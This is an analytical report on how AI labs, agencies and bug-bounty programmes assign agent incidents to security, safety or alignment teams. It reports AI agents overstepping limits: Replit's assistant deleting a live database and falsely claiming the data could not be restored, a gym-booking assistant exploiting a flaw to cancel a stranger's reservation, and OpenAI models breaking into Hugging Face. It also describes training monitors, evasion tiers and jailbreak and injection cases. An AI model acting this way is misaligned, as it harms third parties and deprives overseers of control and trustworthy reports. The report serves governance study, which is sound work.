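OWASP's wording has not been consistent, though. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, includes a graphic that defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", while a later slide has "misaligned or compromised". The graphic is still labelled "release candidate", so it may come from an earlier draft. *OWASP ASI10*, an explanation by the security vendor PointGuard AI, offers a sensible way to reconcile the two definitions. An attack may cause the problem, but the entry is about how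 the agent behaves afterwards.

In OWASP's main example, which involved no attacker, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database in 2025. Sotiropoulos writes that the agent had hallucinated a maintenance task. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* adds that the agent had explicit instructions to change nothing, fabricated thousands of records, and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data.

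OWASP concluded from this, in its 2026 report on the security and governance of agents, that the same team should handle safety failures and security gaps when agents act on live data. As Help Net Security summarises the argument, an attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions that let the assistant delete the database by mistake, so containing the safety failure and closing the security gap are the same job.

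This argument is convincing for the deletion, since an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whatever its reasons. It is less convincing for the false report, because tighter permissions do not make an agent honest about what it has done. A security team that had fixed the access would still be relying on the agent's account of its work.

The rest of OWASP's list is mostly about attacks, and prompt injection is relevant to six of the ten entries. That emphasis may well reflect what security teams encounter, but many of them will use the document as a checklist, and little of it covers agents that misbehave without an attacker.

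### A stranger's place in a gym class

In August 2026 the Australian agency had to apply its categories to a real case. Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* reproduces the start of a report by ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster. A man had asked his AI assistant to book a popular morning gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book months further ahead than the gym allowed.

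Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week. According to the ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and the cancellation went through. Andrew was now third, and the agent could not put the other person back.

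The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published an advisory on 11 August, the day after the ABC report. The advisory classed the episode as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, as described in the May guidance, and referred to specification gaming.

Whether this was specification gaming depends on what Andrew asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list. If so, the label is fair, because the agent met his request in a way he would have rejected. In the passage Schneier quotes, Andrew only asked whether moving up was possible. In that case the agent answered his question by trying it on a real person, which is closer to a reckless test. Both versions describe misaligned agent behaviour, since nobody told the agent to remove anyone.

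A third label, "misuse", appeared in an incident database. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) identifies the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude and explains its classification by saying that the AI system was "used and misused". An automated monitor produces these entries, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official view. But "misuse" implies that Andrew was at fault, while "goal misalignment" implies that the agent was, so sorting incidents by these labels would send the same event to different people.

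The agent breached integrity most clearly of the three security properties. The waiting list was supposed to record who had asked for a place and in what order, and the agent changed it without authorisation. The bookings made months in advance also breached integrity. Confidentiality was at most a side issue, because the harm did not come from learning a secret. Availability in the security sense means that authorised users can reach the system, and the booking system was still running even though the stranger lost access to a class.

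The integrity breach happened in the gym's system, but the agent belonged to Andrew, a customer. Any security staff at the gym could add the missing check but could not switch off Andrew's assistant. The Directorate divides its advice the same way. It advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve what they do, and organisations with online services to look for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. None of the advice is specifically for the company that trained the model.

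### When the agent has permission

The gym case is relatively easy for the three-property test because the agent used a flaw. Suppose instead that the gym runs its own agent, gives it full permission to manage reservations, and tells it to shorten the waiting lists. The agent removes everyone who has waited for more than a week. The lists get shorter, the records accurately show what the agent did, no private information leaks and the website stays up, but some customers have lost their places for no good reason.

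If integrity means that only authorised users change the data, the agent has respected it. If it means that the data are correct, the agent has arguably breached it, because the list is missing people who still want a class. The broader definition would make the gym's agent a security problem, but it would also make the security team responsible for almost any bad decision that someone records in a database, including the airline's inconsistent refunds.

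The uptime agent had permission as well. Switching off the updates breached none of the three properties and improved availability. CAISI's wording still covers the case because it includes behaviour that *threatens* the properties, as an unpatched server does. But an alert triggered only by an actual breach will not go off until someone breaks in.

| Case | Did the agent use access it should not have had? | Security property affected |
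|---|---|---|
| Andrew's assistant cancels a stranger's place | Yes, through a missing check | Integrity |
| Replit's assistant deletes a live database | It had the access, but orders not to use it | Integrity and availability |
| The uptime agent switches off updates | No | None at first; all three under threat |
| The gym's own agent removes people from waiting lists | No | None, unless integrity includes correct decisions |
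| A sales agent misleads customers to meet its target (hypothetical) | No | None |

The sales agent shows the limit of the test most clearly, because it could mislead people without exposing, corrupting or blocking any data. A consumer protection lawyer would recognise the harm at once, and a responsible AI office might too, but a security team using the three properties would have no reason to investigate.

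One proposal is to monitor an agent's purpose as well as its access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), another reply to CAISI, calls for systems to detect when an agent departs from its authorised purpose, even if it has valid credentials and legitimately granted permissions. The think tank suggests measuring "intent deviation" throughout a job and reporting near misses as well as incidents. The six cyber agencies similarly recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline.

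Monitoring an agent's behaviour against its declared intent would help with the Replit assistant, which acted against its instructions. It might not catch the uptime agent, which never stopped pursuing its approved purpose of maximising uptime. A monitor can compare behaviour only with the written intent, and in cases of specification gaming the problem starts with what was written. The Foundation itself asks who declares the intent that is supposed to constrain an agent, and in the server case the operations manager declared it.

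### What security teams can and cannot fix

Treating misaligned behaviour as a security problem has a large practical advantage, because many organisations already have people whose job is to detect trouble, contain it and restore systems. Their main tools also work before anyone knows the cause. Restricting an agent's access limits the damage whether the agent has been hijacked, has misunderstood its task or is gaming its target. This is a good reason to call the security team first when a kind of failure is new and poorly understood.

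Security guidance can also bring in funding. Wallsten and Lam argue that a voluntary NIST standard tends to become a benchmark in negligence cases and to appear in government contracts and insurance. If NIST's guidance on agents includes the third class of risk, a CISO will have a stronger case for a budget to address it. Wallsten and Lam also warn that such standards can burden small firms and favour whichever company's design NIST adopts.

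The existing procedures need some changes, however. The six agencies tell organisations to prepare incident response plans for agent compromise. Containing an agent that misbehaves without being compromised may involve the same first steps, but there is no intruder to remove afterwards, and restoring the agent to its original state would restore the behaviour that caused the incident. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions to return to when an agent becomes unpredictable, which works only if the earlier version behaved well.

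A security team usually cannot change what a model learned in training. *Agent Security RFI*, a reply to CAISI, explains that an agent's behaviour comes from learned parameters instead of explicit code, so nobody can fully specify, trace or patch it as they would ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but says the model itself presents risks those controls were not designed for.

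In the gym case, the booking company can add the missing check. But other users of the same model will still have assistants that may test a cancellation on a stranger's booking, and other websites will lack other checks. Schneier concludes that AI will find and exploit any vulnerability, so defences must improve very fast. This is prudent advice for the gym, which has no influence over its customers' assistants. But if everyone took the agents' behaviour as given, nobody would press the developer to train a model that asks before it cancels someone's booking.

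The agencies' guidance addresses training by telling developers to test for specification gaming. It also recommends working with major AI developers to compile information about threats. But it does not set out how an operator should tell a developer that a model is gaming its instructions when no attacker is involved, so an operator could follow the guidance in full without the developer ever hearing about the problem.

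## Security, safety, alignment and responsible AI teams inside AI laboratories

Suppose the company with the unpatched server does reach the model's developer and reports what the agent did. Someone there must decide whether the security, safety, alignment or ethics team should handle it. The choice matters because these teams have different powers. Some can retrain the model or stop a training run, while others can only advise the people who decide whether to release the next model.

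OpenAI is useful to follow in detail because in 2026 it published a new governance document, reorganised its safety staff and explained how it would stop a misbehaving model during training. These arrangements changed almost monthly that summer, so any description of them needs a date.

### Who does what at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the Safety Systems group since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became the group's interim head. Heidecke's job had covered the alignment of models, the rule-based rewards used to train them, and tests for dangerous capabilities, so much of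 what researchers call alignment was already part of a safety job at OpenAI.

Information security is a separate function. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists three posts: a chief information security officer, a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness. Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on catastrophic risks. Tom's Guide reported in August 2026 that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left the company (*OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*).

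| Work | Who holds it | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Chief information security officer | May 2026 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under Saachi Jain | August 2026 |
| Alignment | Partly Safety Systems, within the research and safety organisation under Mia Glaese | July 2026 |
| Product safeguards | Safety Systems, under Saachi Jain | July 2026 |
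| Ethics | Chloé Bakalar, until her departure | August 2026 |
| Decision to release a model | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | April 2025 |

A good argument for putting safety under research is that correcting a model that exploits loopholes in its instructions usually means training it differently, and the people who can do that are in research. But Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so under the EU code somebody else at OpenAI would have to do the independent monitoring. The Chief Compliance Officer is one candidate, but OpenAI mentions that officer only as someone who may propose changes to the framework.

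The framework's chapter on responsibility names companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code, with the Irish company's directors overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. The document doesn't identify which manager would deal with a misbehaving agent. It is also the public summary of a longer framework that OpenAI prepares under the EU code, and the longer version may well name the executives.

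### The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee

OpenAI created the Preparedness Framework, its main process for deciding on dangerous models, in December 2023. The first version set up two bodies, the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. The team would examine the limits of what models can do, "run evaluations, and synthesize reports" (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*), and the advisory group would consider the results.

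The current version dates from April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group is a set of internal leaders from different parts of the company who oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. A decision passes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model and assess its safeguards.
2. The advisory group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, as described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and makes a recommendation.
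3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

The framework has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

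The advisory group therefore has the skill needed to own a risk, but leadership has the final say and the strongest commercial reason to release. The committee is the check on leadership. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which gives a decision right to people who do not run research or sell products.

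However, a committee of directors can use this power only if somebody tells it about a problem. In the 2026 governance document, OpenAI promises to present material changes to the framework to the committee, but it makes no similar promise about individual cases of misaligned behaviour. Several people in turn would have to think an engineer's discovery serious enough to pass on before any director heard of it.

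### Whether misalignment has a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts risks into tracked categories, which have thresholds, and research categories, which do not yet. According to The Decoder, the tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and bypassing safety mechanisms are research categories, because OpenAI considers them poorly understood or lacks good ways to measure them. Most of the risks that would worry an alignment researcher therefore have no thresholds yet.

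The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework improved on the 2023 version's coverage of alignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review by the AI safety policy newsletter ailabwatch, notes that the 2023 version contained a single sentence on alignment, while the 2025 version prominently covers misalignment in models that OpenAI uses internally. The review still calls the new version "totally inadequate" on misalignment. Its main complaint is that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the company has not committed itself to much.

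OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 goes further by making loss of control one of four categories of systemic risk, the same four that the EU code requires. OpenAI names misalignment with human intent or values as one possible source of loss of control and divides the category into three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, though not at expert level; deceive in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Underperforms subtly on a test when told to |
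| 2 | Match a human expert on long tasks; reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Inserts hidden flaws in software that survive expert review |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods, while monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control | Acquires resources while people actively try to stop it |

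OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", apart from the risks of self-improvement, and attaches no specific action to reaching any of them. Its general rule is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level until it has added further safeguards.

The tiers also share a weakness with other capability thresholds, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The uptime agent's model might be in Tier 1, while a Tier 2 model that can hide flaws from expert reviewers might never disable an update. Capability is a sensible starting point for catastrophic risks, since a model that cannot evade its monitors is easier to catch. But a capability threshold would not assign the server case to anyone.

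A laboratory can also drop a risk from one document and later add it to another. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating it as a matter for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing rules. A year later OpenAI brought the category back as harmful manipulation in its governance framework, most likely because of the EU code. OpenAI says there that it is still working out how to assess the risk and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

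### How a cyber threshold tightened the rules on alignment

In August 2026 OpenAI applied its most severe threshold for the first time, to Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designates the model as Critical, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

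Astra's rating was a judgment about cyber capability, but many of its consequences concerned alignment. It came weeks after OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI explained that both events had led it to slow down. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

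OpenAI had no tracked category for misalignment, so the nearest threshold that could trigger special treatment was the one for cyberattacks. That threshold worked for Astra because the model was exceptionally good at hacking, but it would work less well for a badly aligned model that was only average at hacking. OpenAI appears to have recognised the gap, since it said in the same post that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

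Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's "main security document", while its headline refers to safety rules, and both labels are fair in this case.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation is modelled on the safety cases already used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would make such documentation part of its rules. If it adopts the idea, whoever approves each document will have more influence over misaligned behaviour than anyone who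 reviews a finished model.

### Who can stop a training run

If a model can cause harm during training, a decision made at release comes late. OpenAI's August rules give people much lower in the company some power to act much earlier.

Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where possible, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes at the highest priority to the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". A dangerous run should stop about an hour after the monitors first detect it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

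The rule sends the same alert to three teams, so nobody first has to settle whether the event is a security, safety or research problem. It also makes stopping the default. Whoever wants the run to continue has the burden of proof, so an unsure engineer doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, which might take days.

With three teams responsible, though, each might wait for another to act, and the published rule doesn't give any one of them the final decision if they disagree. OpenAI also didn't publish who may restart a paused run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The company had good reason to promise this, since an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but their significance did not reach the leaders handling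 the response in July. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

| Decision | Who acts or advises | Who has the final say | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run after a severe alert | Safety, security and research teams | The same three teams | August 2026 |
| Restart the run | Not public | Not public | August 2026 |
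| Release a model | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, under the oversight of the board's committee | April 2025 |

In November OpenAI added Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool lets people stop an agent quickly, but someone still has to give them permission to use it.

The same company also has two incident plans. Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff assess whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and whom to notify. A separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan may cover other reportable events. A model that broke into another company's systems would plausibly fall under both. In its governance framework, OpenAI also lists sandboxing models (confining them to isolated computers) alongside screening employees as a measure against insider threats, so at least in this part of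 the document, it treats a misbehaving model much like a disloyal employee.

By November, OpenAI described its safeguards by the stage a model had reached. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Organising the work by stage is better than organising it by subject heading, because the people who can act on a model also change from one stage to the next.

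### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large laboratories also tie their safeguards to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, which define when a model becomes dangerous. Eleven policies cover the security of model weights against theft.

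AI laboratories differ in how they treat misalignment. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, set thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research. It addressed misalignment through the research threshold. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. This version was clearer than most such policies about who makes these decisions, though not about who owns the risk.

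The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. An earlier version had experimental warning levels for "instrumental reasoning", the kind of thinking a model would need to deceive its overseers. Internal councils make the decisions instead of one named officer. A council can bring in several kinds of expertise, but an engineer cannot easily reach one with an urgent warning.

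Microsoft's February 2025 framework covers advanced autonomy as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and it designates risk owners. Meta's first framework, published the same month, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no category for loss of control.

These companies also divide the work among teams with different names. By 2025 Anthropic had a Frontier Red Team for testing dangerous capabilities, an Alignment Science team for research, and a Safeguards team for protecting its products. Google DeepMind had placed its Frontier Safety group inside a larger team for AGI safety and alignment by 2024. Microsoft has an AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and an Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules. A report about the uptime agent might therefore go to a safeguards team in one company, an alignment team in another and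 a responsible AI office in a third.

### Teams closed since 2023

Since 2023, four of these companies have closed or merged teams whose job was to think about harm. The closures started with ethics teams and later included alignment teams.

| Team | When it closed | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the remaining staff; the Office of Responsible AI and product teams kept related work |
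| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Mostly the generative AI product group, with some staff in AI infrastructure |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | Mostly trust and safety |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Other teams; its leader became chief futurist |

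Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's principles to products. When Microsoft was criticized for closing the team, it pointed out that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI elsewhere, in product teams and the central office. Former members replied that product teams often could not see how the central office's principles applied to them, and that explaining this had been their job. Both accounts can be true, because the central office kept its authority to write rules while the company lost some of the skill needed to apply them.

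Meta and Google gave similar reasons for their changes, saying that specialists would have more effect closer to products or in a larger organisation. This is sometimes true. A fairness researcher who works with the people building a chatbot can change it before release, whereas a central team may see only the finished product. But a specialist who joins a product group also reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet. Google's Responsible Innovation team had reviewed new projects against the company's AI principles, and that kind of review is more useful when the reviewer doesn't report to the person who wants the project approved.

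OpenAI founded Superalignment in July 2023 as a research team, not an ethics team, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned less than a year later. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI said that spreading the team's researchers through the company would help it meet its safety goals.

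The two later OpenAI teams were smaller and worked less directly on the models. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to research and publish more independently, and thought no laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready. Mission Alignment, whose name suggests technical research, helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI described the team's closure as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company.

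No documented closure on this list removed a formal power to block a release. Most of these teams advised, researched or reviewed. The closures reduced skill and independence, and left employees without an obvious place to take a particular kind of worry. For example, an employee who finds an agent exploiting loopholes in its instructions may have several former Superalignment researchers as colleagues and still not know which of them is responsible for dealing with it.

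### What an organisation chart can prove

On 17 August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI called this streamlining ahead of a planned stock market listing, but Constantin objected that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

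The next day a spokesperson told Constantin that OpenAI had not disbanded the Preparedness team, and that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. Constantin's update notes that the *Financial Times* had described roughly the same arrangement. The two accounts therefore share much of the same organisation chart but differ on whether it includes a Preparedness team.

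For misaligned behaviour, the list of leaders matters more than the argument over the word. The three areas match the tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework, and none of them is loss of control, though self-improvement overlaps with it. OpenAI does a great deal of alignment research, and someone else there may well be responsible for misalignment, but the spokesperson did not name that person in the answer.

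An organization chart from a known date can show that a post existed, who held it and whom that person reported to. This is enough to reveal some conflicts of interest, such as one executive being responsible for both research and safety. Comparing charts from different dates can show that a team moved or that a written policy is out of date. For example, in May OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to its governance framework, but its August statement named only Jain and three areas of work.

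An organization chart doesn't show whether a team has enough people or computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a place on the chart and a public promise of computing power, but press reports in May 2024 quoted people familiar with the team as saying that it never received what it was promised. A chart also doesn't show what happens when a safety team objects to a launch. That would require records of objections and their outcomes, including launches that the company delayed, and laboratories rarely publish these. Founding or closing a team therefore doesn't by itself prove that a company cares more or less about safety, though a closure is a reason to ask where the team's work went.

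### David Robinson's resignation

People who leave a laboratory can describe what its organisation chart omits. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In October 2026 he resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear power plants, and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

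Robinson's argument concerns iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. In a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. The first claim is hard to dispute but isn't decisive, since engineers in many industries learn from failures they can recover from. The argument depends on the second claim, because trial and error is a reasonable method while each error is small, but a bad one if a single error can do irreparable damage.

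OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It could reasonably point out that in August, before Robinson's essay appeared, it paused training at considerable cost, required more monitoring and began rewriting its framework. Robinson could answer that OpenAI made these changes only after its models had attacked someone else's systems, which is the pattern he criticized.

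He is a credible witness on launches because he led 12 safety reports and would know how much time the company allowed for them and how it responded to bad news. But his is a single account of a company he chose to leave, and the public cannot check it against OpenAI's internal records. The strongest support for it is OpenAI's earlier admission, in August, that weak escalation contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

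The other departures of 2026 are weaker evidence. Heidecke left during a reorganisation and Bakalar a month later, and news stories described both as part of a series of exits by safety leaders. But fast-growing companies often lose senior people, and these departures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people left other departments. The blog Bot Mutiny, relaying a TechCrunch story, also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Even so, such dismissals could make the remaining researchers more cautious about whom they warn, which an organisation chart would not show.

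The problem Robinson complained about also limits what OpenAI's new rules can achieve. The three teams that receive a severe alert are now allowed to pause a run. Whether they do so when the alert is ambiguous and a launch is a week away depends on how the last person who paused one was treated.

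## How bug reports and incidents are sorted into security, safety or neither

A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing a file, or a customer whose agent has deleted a database, can usually report it through a form on the developer's website. Many of these forms belong to bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders who privately report flaws in its products. These programmes are voluntary and separate from the incident reports that some laws require. A programme's rules are a good guide to which problems the company has prepared someone to handle.

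### What happens to a report

The finder submits a description of the problem, with steps to reproduce it. Staff check whether the report is within the programme's scope. If it is, they rate the problem's severity and assign the report to the team in charge of the affected product, which fixes the flaw or closes the report without a change.

The scope check determines which team handles a report and what the reporter can expect. Anthropic's security bounty policy, published in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, commits the company to acknowledging reports within three business days, trying to keep the reporter updated, and taking no legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. If staff decide that a report concerns the model's behaviour rather than a security vulnerability, it may go to another team's inbox or have to be submitted through a feedback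 button, with fewer promises to the reporter.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty, for problems that pose real risks but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The two teams sort submissions together and may move a report between programmes "depending on scope and ownership". This is sensible because reporters don't need to know how OpenAI divides its work.

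Google opened a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Microsoft publishes a classification that its security staff use to rate AI flaws, and runs bounties for particular products.

| Company and date of rules | Accepted | Sent elsewhere or excluded | Does an agent that misbehaves without an attacker qualify? |
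|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's data, leak information or steal model parameters, among others | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems go to the feedback button in each product | No |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Attacks that manipulate a model's responses or extract private data, with a severity rating | Content problems go through the security portal as "AI derived harm", with no severity rating | No category, but Microsoft can classify new problems at its discretion |
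| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | Yes, if the harm is plausible and material |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Flaws in code and infrastructure; in a separate programme, jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Other jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations go to an email address | No category, but the same address takes safety issues |

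### A hidden instruction that leaks a file

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document. When a victim asks an AI assistant to summarise it, the assistant sends one of the victim's private files to the attacker. This prompt injection obviously involves an adversary and a loss of confidentiality.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are outside the program's scope, but that Google accepts attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. This most likely means that Google pays nothing for a prompt injection alone, but up to $15,000 for an attack on its main products that uses one to steal a file.

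Microsoft also rates prompt injections by their result. An injection is Critical if an attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something. During a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, Microsoft said that injections affecting only the attacker typically earn nothing. The maximum standard reward was $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses and $30,000 for injecting code into the software.

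OpenAI accepts a report of a prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic's rules are harder to apply because its bounty covers code but excludes the model's responses, and a successful injection usually involves both. An attack would count as a code flaw if it bypassed the prompt that asks for the user's permission before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a command. In May, though, Anthropic was already working on a general fix for these bypasses and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

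### A jailbreak that yields harmful text

Suppose someone talks a chatbot into writing text that its developer has forbidden. The text goes to the person who asked for it, and no other user loses anything.

Google sends this report to product feedback. Microsoft gives it no severity rating but may investigate it, depending on how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme, and lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it is not interested in.

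Both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks when the potential harm was serious enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) in safeguards the company had not yet released.

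The handling of jailbreak reports became more formal in the summer of 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that US officials heard within days of Claude Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The results were apparently useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public.

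After re-releasing the model, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in July and opened a HackerOne programme to receive reports of them. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it.

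The first score depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today rates 0, because every scanner detects it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI abuse before the new programme, similarly excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools.

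### A database deleted unprompted

In the third report, a company asked a coding agent to tidy up some test files, and the agent deleted the live customer database. There was no attacker, and nobody had mentioned the database.

Under Google's rules, a customer who finds that a controller has lost control of an agent would probably have to report it through product feedback. The reward programme covers only the results of attacks, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's request that people report "jailbreaks and alignment issues" through the product. Yet Kotsovinos and Flynn announced the programme together with the principle that agents must have well-defined human controllers.

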